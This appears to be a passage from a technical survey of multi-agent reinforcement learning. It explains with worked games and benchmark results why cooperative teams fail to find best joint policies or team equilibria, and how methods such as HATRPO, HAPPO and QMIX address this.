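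The difference between choosing a response to each opponent and finding one strategy that works against all of them is central to *SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a method that trains agents from logical specifications. In the paper's example, a ship has to reach a cell on a small grid without meeting a pirate, and neither can see the other. If the ship knows which of the two routes the pirate is guarding, it can take the other one, but neither route is safe against every pirate strategy. The specification for a single strategy against all opponents has the form "there is a ship strategy such that, for every pirate strategy, …". Even for specifications of this form, *SLICR* uses a learning objective that averages the probability of success uniformly over the opponents' strategies, and this average can be high even when the probability of success against one of them is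 zero. In the matching game, averaging over "always 0" and "always 1" has the same effect as facing an opponent who tosses a fair coin.

Finally, the opponent may be learning too. The team then adjusts x to increase V(x, y_t) while y_t keeps changing, so its objective is not a fixed function of x. If both teammates pick 1, the opponent learns to pick 1, the teammates learn to switch to 0, and the opponent follows them. In principle, we could count the opponent's network weights as hidden memory, because its learning rule is fixed. The team would then maximise its reward over the opponent's entire training, and might gain by misleading the opponent early on. Standard cooperative methods do not attempt this, because they maximise the return of one episode at a time.

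| Opponent in the matching game | What the team maximises | Best result with independent policies |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin every round | V(x, y) | 1/2 |
| Always 0 or always 1, drawn once per episode | Average of V over the two | 1/2 in one round, close to 1 per round in long episodes |
| Best-responds to the team's policy | φ(x) | 1/4 |
| Learns while the team learns | No fixed function | None defined |

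### A perfect learner leaves the equilibrium

It might seem that the right fixed opponent would solve the problem. In the TME of the matching game the opponent picks each number with probability 1/2, so let the team train against exactly that opponent. Its objective is

V(x, y*) = ½[p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)].

Write p₁ = 1/2 + u and p₂ = 1/2 + w, so that u and w measure how far each teammate is from a fair coin. The objective and the worst-case value become

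V(x, y*) = 1/4 + uw,

φ(x) = 1/4 + uw − |u + w|/2.

The team's equilibrium policy, u = w = 0, is a saddle point of the training objective. The return rises if both teammates lean towards the same number and falls if they lean towards different ones. It is highest when both always pick 0 or both always pick 1. Either of these policies has a return of 1/2, twice the equilibrium payoff, but a worst-case value of 0.

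| Each teammate's probability of picking 1 | Return against the fair coin | Worst-case value φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

When both teammates lean by a small amount ε, the team gains ε² against the training opponent and loses about ε in the worst case. The training curve would therefore barely rise while the team's worst-case payoff fell.

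Gradient ascent leads to a corner from almost every starting point. The slope of V with respect to p₁ is p₂ − 1/2, so each teammate moves towards the number the other favours. Both end up always picking 1 if p₁ + p₂ starts above 1, and always picking 0 if it starts below 1. Only a start with p₁ + p₂ exactly 1 leads to the TME, and the randomness of sampled rewards would soon push the team off that line. A learner that optimises the joint policy directly would jump straight to a corner, so a better cooperative learner leaves the TME more reliably.

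Exploitability also rises, from 1/4 at the TME to 1/2. After perfect training the team cannot improve its payoff, but an opponent who switched to the team's number would cut that payoff from 1/2 to 0.

Choosing another fixed opponent does not help, because separate fair coins earn 1/4 against any q, while one of the two corners always earns at least 1/2. Drawing the opponent from a mixture in a one-round game does not help either, since the mixture is equivalent to another value of q. Both changes fail because a cooperative problem always has a deterministic solution, and predictable teams do badly in the matching game.

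If the teammates can follow a shared signal, the equilibrium policy does maximise the team's return against the fair coin. Suppose they both pick 1 with probability c and both pick 0 otherwise. They earn 1/2 against the fair coin for every c, but their worst-case value is the smaller of c and 1 − c. The equilibrium policy, c = 1/2, is therefore one of infinitely many optimal policies, and training does not favour it over always picking 1. The tie holds only if the opponent's coin is exactly fair. If the opponent picks 1 with probability 0.51, the only best response is for both teammates to pick 0 every time.

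### Fixed opponents in a standard benchmark

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), one of the most widely used tests of cooperative learning, is a two-team game with a fixed opponent. *SMAClite* (2023) reports that, with the random seed held constant, changing the official difficulty level did not change the rewards of randomly acting agents, to at least the tenth decimal place. The enemy units appear to follow a single order in the map file to advance to a certain point and attack what they meet.

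Teams learn to exploit such habits. Deng and colleagues describe a map on which enemy units can walk to their destination and get stuck there, so trained teams hide at first and then kill them one at a time. On another map, two marines face a single zealot, a melee fighter that turns towards whichever marine is attacking. The marines take turns attacking to keep it changing direction. When Deng and colleagues changed the script so that the zealot keeps to one target, none of the five algorithms they trained against it ever won.

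They also trained four algorithms against the default opponent for ten million steps and tested them against the new scripts. On 12 of 23 maps, none of the four won a game. Some of those maps may be hard under the new scripts, as the zealot map is, so the best evidence comes from maps where a team can learn to beat them. On one map with a force of infantry and a medical transport, QMIX won 99% of battles after training against the new scripts and none after training against the default opponent.

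A few skills did transfer. QPLEX, a relative of QMIX, won 36% of its games against the new scripts when three ranged units faced three zealots, but 86% when they faced five. Deng and colleagues suggest that a team can beat three zealots through aggression alone, while beating five requires alternating between retreating and shooting, a tactic that works against many opponents. The pattern did not hold for HAPPO, a policy gradient method, whose win rate fell from 37% to 0.

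The benchmark in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly treats this variation as a change in the environment. It keeps the scenario the same and varies several settings of the opponents' scripted behaviour.

### A stationary opponent, self-play or a population

Leroy and colleagues compared three kinds of training opponent. They modified SMAC so that learning algorithms could control both sides, and used two symmetric maps, one with three marines per side and the other with three stalkers and five zealots per side. The first group of teams trained against a fixed heuristic whose units walk towards the enemy's starting point and shoot the nearest unit in range. The second group trained in self-play. The third trained in populations of five learning teams, in which each team played against itself and the other four.

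They repeated this with three value-based methods: QMIX; MAVEN, which adds a mechanism for exploration; and QVMix, which also learns the value of each state. Each method had ten runs per type of training, which produced 10 heuristic-trained teams, 10 self-play teams and 50 population-trained teams, or 210 teams per map across the three methods. Each team learned from ten million samples. After training, the teams played one another, 20 games per pairing, and were rated with Elo, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

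Population training produced the highest-rated teams, followed by self-play and then training against the heuristic, except with MAVEN on the larger map, where the differences were small. On average, self-play and population-trained teams won more than 60% of their games against heuristic-trained teams. Ratings varied widely within populations, so Leroy and colleagues recommend selecting the best team from each one. Population training used about five times as many game steps as self-play. On the small map, self-play teams trained with QMIX and QVMix eventually overtook the population-trained teams in direct matches.

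Training against the heuristic, a stationary opponent, gave different results on the two maps. On the small map, the teams trained this way were the best at beating the heuristic but still did badly against other teams, as the theory predicts. On the larger map, the heuristic was stronger than every trained team, and even the teams that trained against it hardly ever beat it until late in training. Their poor ratings on that map may be due more to incomplete learning than to specialisation.

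Elo ratings also measure average success against a particular pool of opponents, and 50 of the 70 teams in each method's pool came from population training. This could favour population-trained teams, which had practised against similar opponents and, in a few cases, the same ones. No one trained a new opponent to beat the finished teams, so the experiment does not estimate φ or show how close any team came to a TME.

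Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *StarCraft+*, ran a similar comparison with eight algorithms. They trained teams against the built-in opponent, against another learning team, or against a random choice among nine frozen opponents. Teams from the second and third groups then played teams trained only against the built-in opponent, and both groups won more often than they lost. Training against a learning team worked slightly better than training against the frozen mixture, but this may reflect longer training, because the standard settings allow ten million steps with a learning opponent and two million with the mixture. The result supports the finding by Leroy and colleagues that training against a single stationary opponent works poorly, but it is weak evidence about worst-case performance because the test opponents were all narrowly trained.

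Specialisation can also occur without a stationary opponent. *PillagerBench* (2025) had a team of language-model agents in Minecraft play 20 consecutive episodes against an identical team, with regular tests against built-in opponents. The team's average score difference in these tests improved from −8 to −1.8 points after 15 episodes in one scenario, but fell from 3 to −5.2 after 20 in the other. In the first scenario, opponents have little effect on a team's own goals, so r_y and P_y are nearly the same for every y, and what the team learns against one opponent remains useful against others. In the second, self-play had not prepared the team for the built-in opponents' strategies.

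## Why can teammates miss the best joint policy even against a fixed opponent?

Against a fixed opposing policy, a team best response is the best joint policy in a cooperative game. Cooperative learning methods often settle on a worse policy, even with two teammates who have only a few actions each.

### When no single change helps

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*, describe a game between two teams of two. If both opponents always pick 0, the first team earns:

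| | Teammate 2 picks 0 | Teammate 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate 1 picks 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Teammate 1 picks 1 | −1 | 2 |

Suppose both teammates pick action 0 and earn a reward of 1. A teammate who switches to action 1 alone lowers the reward to 0 or −1, so neither has a reason to change, although they would earn 2 if both switched. Policy gradients get stuck here too. If each teammate tries action 1 with a small probability ε, one tries it alone with probability about 2ε, but both try it together with probability only ε². The losses outweigh the gain, so learning pushes both teammates back towards action 0.

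*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proves that a Nash equilibrium can fall arbitrarily far below the best joint policy, even in a purely cooperative game. In the table above, for example, both teammates picking 0 would still be an equilibrium if the 2 were replaced by a million.

Teammates can also do harm by changing at the same time. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give this example:

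| | Teammate 2 picks 0 | Teammate 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate 1 picks 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Teammate 1 picks 1 | 2 | −1 |

Suppose each teammate picks action 0 more than 60% of the time, and each then switches to the best action against the other's current policy. That action is 1 for both, so they earn −1, the lowest possible reward. At the next update, each faces a partner who always picks action 1, so both switch back to action 0 and earn a reward of 0. They can alternate like this forever without earning the reward of 2.

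Small enough steps prevent this clash, because the teammates' gradients together make up the gradient of the shared reward, so a small step along all of them at once increases it. PPO-style limits on step size may be too loose to ensure this. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two teammates each draw a number from a bell curve, and the reward is the product. The curves start centred at −0.25 and 0.25, and one update can move a centre by at most 1. The first teammate moves up to 0.75 because its partner's number is positive on average, while the second moves down to −0.75 because its partner's is negative. Either change alone would have raised the expected reward, but together they lower it from −0.0625 to −0.5625.

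### When exploration makes the best action look bad

Early in training, teammates act largely at random, and each learns how well its own actions do on average against a partner who is also acting at random. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the danger with a game of three actions, A, B and C:

| | Teammate 2 picks A | Teammate 2 picks B or C |
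|---|---|---|
| Teammate 1 picks A | 3 | −6 |
| Teammate 1 picks B or C | −6 | 0 |

Against a partner who picks all three actions equally often, A earns −3 on average, while B and C earn −2, so both teammates learn to avoid A. A earns more than B or C only if the partner picks it with a probability above 2/5, and under uniform exploration that probability is 1/3. A redundant action is enough to cause this failure. If B and C were a single action, each teammate would try A half the time, and A would earn more on average.

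Researchers call this error relative overgeneralisation. The team drifts to a worse equilibrium because the actions that lead there do better against an arbitrary partner. A standard test is the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998 and *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses in repeated form:

| | Teammate 2 picks A | Teammate 2 picks B | Teammate 2 picks C |
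|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate 1 picks A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Teammate 1 picks B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Teammate 1 picks C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

C has the best average reward for both teammates, so they start by moving to C and earn 5. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how one teammate then discovers that B raises the reward to 6, and the other follows, which raises it to 7. They stop there because a teammate who tries A alone lowers the reward from 7 to −30.

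In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), three baseline methods scored 150 to 175 out of a possible 275 in the repeated climbing game, or 6 to 7 per round. They also played the penalty game, where a safe pair of actions gives a reward of 2 and two risky pairs give 10, but teammates who aim for different risky pairs receive a penalty k. With a random partner, a risky action averages (k + 10)/3 and the safe one 2/3, so the safe action has the higher average once k is below −8. The results fit this calculation, as all three baselines scored the maximum of 250 with no penalty but only 50 with every penalty from −25 to −100.

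More accurate estimates do not solve the problem. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave two agents in a small gridworld the exact values of their actions. Ordinary learners still tended to settle at an inferior meeting place, because at the best one the team loses 10 if a partner strays by a single step.

When teammates must estimate values from experience, they can also misjudge rare joint actions. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a value network mostly fits the joint actions that occur often in its training data, so its estimates for the others can be poor. Suppose each teammate explores 10% of the time by choosing evenly among three actions. On average, it then tries any particular action other than its current preferred one once in 30 decisions. Two teammates try the right pair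 of new actions together once in 900 decisions, and three try the right combination once in 27,000.

The search also becomes harder because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size. In a gridworld battle that Liu and colleagues use, each player has 21 actions, so a team of three has 9,261 joint actions, a team of six has about 86 million, and a team of sixteen has about 1.4 × 10²¹. A single learner for the whole team avoids the coordination errors described above, but it may help only small teams. When Liu and colleagues compared three training methods, the one that learned joint policies directly was the least exploitable with teams of three and six, but not with teams of twelve and sixteen.

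Relative overgeneralisation still affects recent methods. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) tested several in a game where only the agents with the highest private signals should act. Adding a penalty for badly matched actions sharply reduced the success of every baseline.

### When teammates share one network

Many cooperative methods train one policy network for all teammates, which can rule out good joint policies before learning begins. In the simplest case, two teammates earn 1 if they pick different numbers:

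| | Teammate 2 picks 0 | Teammate 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate 1 picks 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Teammate 1 picks 1 | 1 | 0 |

With separate policies, one teammate can always pick 0 and the other always 1. If they share a network and receive the same input, both pick 1 with the same probability p, so they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. Kuba and colleagues extend the example to any even number n of teammates, who earn 1 only if the first half all pick one number and the second half all pick the other. The best shared policy earns 2/2ⁿ, so ten teammates sharing a policy earn at most 1/512 of what they could with separate policies.

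This result depends on the network being unable to tell teammates apart. If they observe different things, or each receives an identity number as an extra input, one network can produce different behaviour for each. Zhong and colleagues point out that even with identity numbers, what the network learns for one teammate can interfere with what it learns for another when they have different abilities and goals.

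Sharing often helps in practice because it lets the network learn from every teammate's experience. Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO with and without sharing on ten StarCraft maps, and sharing gave the higher median win rate on all of them. The difference was negligible on easy maps but large on some hard ones. On one map with a mixed force, the median win rate was 91% with sharing and 13% without. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that sharing worked well in a traffic task with interchangeable agents and less well in tasks with specialised roles, such as controlling a robotic hand. The StarCraft results show that units of different types can share a network successfully, so differences between teammates matter less than whether the best joint policy requires them to act differently on identical inputs.

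### When teammates know different things

Private information can prevent even perfect learners from achieving the best result. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Each of two rescuers receives a private signal that is correct 80% of the time, then enters a door. They score 10 if both choose the right door, −10 if both choose the wrong one, and a different negative score if they split up. A controller who saw both signals would always send the rescuers through the same door and would average 6, whatever the penalty for splitting up.

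| Score for splitting up | Both follow their signals | Both always enter the left door |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5.36 | 0 |
| −10 | 2.8 | 0 |
| −20 | −0.4 | 0 |

When the penalty for splitting up is 20, the rescuers do best to ignore their signals, even though the signals are as accurate as before. A team that learned to ignore them would have found its best joint policy, so its low score would not be evidence of poor training.

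Private information can also trap learners when the penalty for splitting up is moderate. Suppose splitting up scores −10 and both rescuers always enter the left door. If only one starts following its signal, the average score falls from 0 to −2, although it would rise to 2.8 if both did. The trap exists whenever the score for splitting up is between −18.75 and −6. If that score is −2, one rescuer can raise the average to 2 by following its signal alone, and its partner can then do the same.

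Always entering the right door works as well as always entering the left, so two separate training runs may adopt different conventions. Each team would perform well, but a pair with one rescuer from each team would split up every time. In longer games, a partner's next action may depend on everything it has observed so far, so a teammate has to estimate those observations as well as the state of the game.

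### A trap that grows with the team

In the two-team game by Xu and colleagues in which everyone should pick 0, coordination becomes harder as the teams grow. Each team has N players, who pick 0 or 1. The payoffs use a tiny number ε and a moderate number C, with 0 < ε ≪ C ≪ N, where ≪ means "much smaller than":

| | Opponents all pick 0 | k opponents pick 1 (0 < k < N) | Opponents all pick 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
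| Team all picks 0 | 0 | εk | C |
| j teammates pick 1 (0 < j < N) | −εj | j − k | j − N |
| Team all picks 1 | −C | N − k | 0 |

If everyone picks 0, any team that changes even one choice lowers its own payoff, so this is a team Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in the game. Everyone picking 1 is an inferior Nash equilibrium. If one teammate switches to 0 alone, the team's payoff falls by a point, and it falls by another with each further switch until the last teammate switches, when it jumps from −(N − 1) to C.

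Theorem 4.1 covers self-play with learning rules that have a property Xu and colleagues call preference preservation. Under such a rule, if one action has looked at least as good as another at every step so far, its probability relative to the other cannot fall. Fictitious self-play, replicator dynamics and multiplicative weights all have this property. Such a rule never reaches the better equilibrium if, for every player, the initial probability that all its teammates pick 0 is at most 1/(N + 1 + 2C + ε).

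A player who picks 1 instead of 0 earns the team one extra point unless all of its teammates or all of its opponents pick 0. In self-play, both exceptions are rare if the teammates seldom all pick 0, and below the threshold they are too rare to outweigh the extra point. Every player therefore moves towards 1, which makes the exceptions even rarer, and this repeats at the next step.

Random starting policies are very likely to fall below the threshold. The probability that all teammates pick 0 is a product of N − 1 numbers, so it typically shrinks exponentially as the team grows, while the threshold shrinks only about as fast as 1/N. If the starting probabilities are uniformly random, self-play reaches the better equilibrium with probability at most exp(−Ω(N)), so its chance of success falls at least exponentially with team size. *Learning Global Nash Equilibrium in Team Competitive Games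 with Generalized Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) again uses a counter-example of this kind against self-play.

As mentioned earlier, more starting points lead to the better equilibrium against fixed opponents than in self-play (Theorem 4.2). Picking 0 is always better against opponents who all pick 0, but against opponents who all pick 1 it is better exactly when the probability that all teammates pick 0 exceeds 1/(N + C). In self-play, the opponents move towards 0 as the team does, which reduces the team's gain from uniting on 0. Xu and colleagues follow both kinds of training from the same starting point and show by induction that the advantage of picking 0 is never smaller against the fixed team than in self-play.

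The difference can be large. Take N = 10, C = 3 and ε = 0.01, and suppose all players start with the same probability of picking 0. The payoffs then give these requirements for reaching the better equilibrium:

| Opponents during training | Required starting probability of picking 0 |
|---|---|
| A copy of the learning team | Above about 98.5% |
| Fixed, all pick 1 | Above about 75% |
| Fixed, all pick 0 | Any |

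Even this larger set of good starting points may be small. If the ten teammates start with independent, uniformly random probabilities and face opponents who all pick 1, the chance that even one teammate initially prefers 0 is below 1.4%. If none does, they all move towards 1, just as in self-play. The problem is easy against opponents who all pick 0, but choosing those opponents in advance requires already knowing the equilibrium. Theorem 4.2 therefore shows that fixing the opponent can help, but not that a team will probably find its best response.

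### Team rock-paper-scissors

Another game from Xu and colleagues has a trap of the same kind, but its team Nash equilibrium requires randomising. Two teams of two play rock-paper-scissors, and each team's move depends on both of its members. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The trap that Xu and colleagues describe exists under this rule:

| | Teammate 2 picks 0 | Teammate 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
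| Teammate 1 picks 0 | Rock | Paper |
| Teammate 1 picks 1 | Paper | Scissors |

(Their written rule swaps Paper and Scissors, which would move the trap from all 1s to all 0s.)

If all four players pick 1, both teams play Scissors and tie. A player who switches alone turns its team's move into Paper, which loses to Scissors, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if both teammates switched, they would play Rock and win. The exploitability is 2 because each team could gain 1 by switching together.

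Self-play leads players into this trap. If all four players pick 1 with probability p, then picking 1 earns a player 1 − 3p + 3p² more than picking 0. This is at least 1/4 for every p, so all four players keep moving towards 1. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, which began with both teams playing Rock, self-play and fictitious self-play likewise ended at Scissors and stayed there.

Against opponents who always play Scissors, a teammate prefers 0 if its partner picks 0 more than a third of the time. Teammates who each start by picking 0 half the time therefore learn to play Rock, but a team that starts at the trap stays there. This explains why Xu and colleagues found that a method trained against fixed opponents escaped the trap when each new policy started from scratch, but not when each one continued from the previous policy.

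In the team Nash equilibrium, each team plays Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often. Teammates who randomise separately cannot do this, because they would have to both pick 0 a third of the time and both pick 1 a third of the time, and, as in the matching game, at least one of those probabilities is at most 1/4. The best payoff they can guarantee is about −0.155, when each picks 1 with probability about 0.423, whereas with a shared signal they can guarantee 0.

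*Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* uses a different rule to show how a shared network can cause a trap. The team plays Scissors whenever its first member picks b, Rock if both pick a, and Paper if the first picks a and the second picks b. Suppose the opponents always play Rock, and the teammates share a policy that picks a with probability x. They play Paper with probability x(1 − x) and Scissors with probability 1 − x, so on average they earn

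x(1 − x) − (1 − x) = −(1 − x)².

This is never above 0, so the best shared policy is to play Rock too and tie every round. With separate policies, the first teammate can always pick a and the second always b, so the team plays Paper and wins every round.

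## Which cooperative learning methods guarantee improvement or convergence?

When the opponent is fixed, a learning method can offer one of three guarantees. The weakest is that the team's return never falls from one update to the next. A stronger one is that the teammates reach a Nash equilibrium, where none of them gains by changing policy alone. The strongest is that they find the best joint policy, which is the team best response. Most neural-network methods guarantee at most a Nash equilibrium, and only for an idealised version of the method. A few methods provably find the best joint policy, but they need much stronger assumptions.

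### Independent policy gradient

In the simplest method, every teammate performs gradient ascent on its own policy and ignores how the others learn. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) writes the update as

πᵢ(· | s) ← projection of [ πᵢ(· | s) + η ∂V/∂πᵢ(· | s) ],

where η is the step size and the projection turns the result back into valid probabilities. The derivative for action a is proportional to how often the team visits state s, multiplied by the average return of a when the other teammates follow their current policies.

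All teammates use gradient ascent on the same function, the team's return, so with small enough steps the return rises until no teammate can improve it to first order. If the others' policies stay fixed, each teammate faces an ordinary Markov decision process. In such a process, a policy that can't be improved to first order is optimal, provided that every state has some chance of being visited. A point where all the teammates stop is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

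Convergence can be very slow. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that natural policy gradient, a variant that measures step size by the change in action probabilities instead of parameters, converges to Nash equilibria for small enough steps. In two experiments, it was also faster than the plain gradient. The proof covers all Markov potential games, in which a single function tracks what any player gains by changing its policy alone. These include cooperative games, where the shared return is that function. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the number of iterations needed to come within ε of a Nash equilibrium eventually grows like 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in the best earlier bound. This proof assumes that the learners know the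 exact value of their current policies.

None of these results says which Nash equilibrium the team will reach. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) proves that no general guarantee of the best joint policy is possible for methods of this type, even with two teammates and one state. In its example, the teammates earn 1 if both pick 0, 2 if both pick 1, and nothing if they differ. If they pick 1 with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they earn

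1 − p₁ − p₂ + 3p₁p₂.

A teammate gains by moving towards 1 only if its partner picks 1 more than a third of the time. When both always pick 0, the team is therefore at a strict local optimum, and small random disturbances will not dislodge it. With small steps, the projected gradient leads the team there whenever p₁ + p₂ starts below 2/3, as it does for two-ninths of uniformly random starting points.

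For a single controller that chooses both actions, by contrast, policy gradient does reach the best joint policy.

### Why updating in sequence helps

Gradient steps must be small partly because teammates who change at the same time can undo each other's gains. Kuba and colleagues avoid this by updating the teammates one after another, so that each takes account of the changes already made. Their method rests on an identity for the advantage, which is how much better a joint action a is than the team's average behaviour in state s:

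A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Put the n teammates in any order. Let Q_m(s, a₁, …, a_m) be the expected return if the first m take these actions now and the rest follow their current policies. Then Q₀ is V(s) and Q_n is Q(s, a). Teammate m's own advantage, given the actions of those before it, is

A_m = Q_m − Q_{m−1}.

Adding these up gives

A₁ + A₂ + … + A_n = (Q₁ − Q₀) + (Q₂ − Q₁) + … + (Q_n − Q_{n−1}) = Q_n − Q₀ = A(s, a).

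*Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (2022) shows that the joint advantage equals the sum of each teammate's advantage given the actions before it, because every intermediate term cancels. This holds for any reward. So if each teammate in turn finds an action with a positive advantage given the earlier actions, the joint action is an improvement.

The game from Zhong and colleagues in which simultaneous updates go wrong illustrates this. The teammates earn 0 if both pick 0, 2 if they differ, and −1 if both pick 1. Suppose each picks 0 with probability 0.7, so they earn 0.75 on average. If teammate 1 switches to 1, the average rises to 1.1, an advantage of 0.35. Teammate 2 then evaluates its actions given that teammate 1 picks 1. Picking 0 earns 2, an advantage of 0.9 over the 1.1 average. The two advantages sum to 1.25, which equals the rise from 0.75 to 2.

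In games with more than one state, changing the policy also changes which states the team visits, so advantages measured under the old policy become less accurate. Kuba and colleagues therefore penalise large changes. In the version by Zhong and colleagues, the new return J satisfies

J(new) ≥ J(old) + Σ (L_m − C · D_m), summed over the teammates.

L_m is teammate m's average advantage under its new policy over the states that the old policy visits, with the teammates before it already using their new policies. D_m is the largest change in teammate m's policy in any state, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The constant is C = 4γ · max|A| / (1 − γ)².

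Each teammate in turn chooses the policy that maximises L_m − C · D_m. Keeping its current policy would make this term zero, so the maximum is never negative. This guarantees monotonic improvement, meaning that the return never falls.

A second theorem is that if the order of updates is random and every order has a positive probability, every limit point of the sequence of joint policies is a Nash equilibrium. The random order matters because a teammate who could gain by changing alone will eventually update first and make that change.

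These proofs assume that all teammates see the full state, that they know the advantages exactly, and that each has its own policy. Zhong and colleagues justify the full-state assumption on the grounds that planning with private observations can take more than exponential time in the worst case.

### No improvement in the matching game

A method can satisfy a monotonic improvement guarantee without improving at all. Suppose the matching game repeats with discount factor γ = 0.9 against an opponent who tosses a new fair coin every round. The teammates' expected reward is 1/2 in each round where they match and 0 where they differ.

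Suppose both teammates start with separate fair coins, so p₁ = p₂ = 1/2. If only teammate 1 changes its policy, it still matches its partner half the time and the team still earns 1/4 per round. L₁ is therefore zero for every policy, while any change makes the penalty C · D₁ positive, so teammate 1's only optimal update is to keep its current policy. The same is true for teammate 2, so neither changes its policy, regardless of who updates first.

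The return stays at 2.5 forever, although the teammates would get 5 if they always picked the same number. Both theorems hold, because the return never falls and it is a Nash equilibrium for both teammates to flip fair coins.

In a single round, γ is 0 and the penalty disappears. Every policy of teammate 1 is then equally good, so the outcome depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. If teammate 1 chooses "always 1", teammate 2 will follow and the team will earn 1/2, but if teammate 1 keeps its coin, nothing changes. Noise in sampled rewards would also move a practical learner away from the fair coins, which are a saddle point, but it would not move a team out of the strict local optimum in the game with rewards of 1 and 2.

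The stalled team is playing its team-maxmin policy, so escaping the stall would lower its worst-case value φ. The guarantees in this section apply to V(x, y) for one fixed y, not to φ.

### From the theorem to HATRPO and HAPPO

The exact algorithm changes policies too slowly and needs too much computation for large games. When the largest advantage is 1 in absolute value, the penalty coefficient C is 360 at γ = 0.9 and 39,600 at γ = 0.99, so the penalty outweighs the gain from all but tiny policy changes. The algorithm must also check every state to find the largest policy change.

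Kuba and colleagues derived two practical algorithms. HATRPO (heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation) replaces the penalty with a limit on the average policy change over visited states. It starts with a large step and shrinks it until the step is within the limit and improves the objective. HAPPO, the counterpart of PPO, is simpler to compute and removes the incentive to move an action's probability outside a fixed range around its old value.

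Both need to know how good an action is given the earlier teammates' new policies, although the recorded games come from their old ones. They correct for this by weighting each recorded advantage by

(new probability of the earlier teammates' actions) / (old probability of those actions).

If teammate 1 has raised the probability of its recorded action from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, that record counts 1.2 times as much when teammate 2 updates. The whole team can then use one estimate of the joint advantage, so its members don't need separate critics.

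Zhong and colleagues later proved a more general theorem that covers both algorithms. They show that HAPPO's objective equals the teammate's average advantage minus a penalty that is never negative and vanishes near the old policy. If a method uses a penalty of this kind, suitably limits the step size and updates teammates in random order, its return never falls between updates and converges to the return of a Nash equilibrium. The theorem assumes that each teammate maximises its objective exactly. In practice, neural network policies are trained with a few gradient steps on sampled data, so the return can fall.

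The experiments suggest that updating in sequence helps most when teammates have different roles. On a simulated humanoid whose 17 agents control different body parts, MAPPO failed to learn, while HAPPO learned to walk. On a hard football counterattack against scripted opponents, HAPPO scored in 88% of attempts, compared with 77% for MAPPO and 3% for QMIX. Results were closer in StarCraft, where teams consist mostly of similar units. With 27 marines against 30, HATRPO won 94% of battles, MAPPO 80% and HAPPO 77%. In the humanoid, football and StarCraft tests, MAPPO's teammates shared one network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sequential updates. In three tests with pairs of robotic hands, MAPPO's teammates had separate networks, and HAPPO did better in all three.

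The reasoning behind sequential updates fails when teammates share a network, because one teammate's update also changes the policies of teammates whose turn has not come. *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this corrupts the probability ratios used to correct later updates.

Other methods have since adopted the sequential scheme. *SeeUPO* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning for AI agents, while S-PSRO (from Liu and colleagues) and H-PSRO use sequential updates when training against a growing set of opponents. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) applies turn-taking on a larger scale, alternating between one global agent and a single policy that represents many local agents. This method is also designed to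 find an approximate Nash equilibrium, so it can still settle on a poor one even though it scales better.

### Splitting the team's value

Value-based methods try to find the best joint action directly. For a team of n members with k actions each, value factorisation avoids comparing all kⁿ joint actions by building the joint value out of one function Qᵢ per teammate. Each teammate picks the action with the highest Qᵢ, and the method works if these choices together maximise the joint value:

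the best joint action = (teammate 1's best action under Q₁, …, teammate n's best action under Q_n).

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Son and colleagues (2019) with formalising this condition, which is known as Individual-Global-Max.

Value decomposition networks (VDN) satisfy the condition by adding the individual values:

Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_n.

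*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes QMIX, which replaces the sum with a neural network called a mixer. The mixer's weights are never negative, so raising any Qᵢ never lowers Q_tot, and Q_tot is highest when every Qᵢ is at its highest. Other networks generate these weights from the full state, which lets the state affect Q_tot in any way. The mixer is needed only during training.

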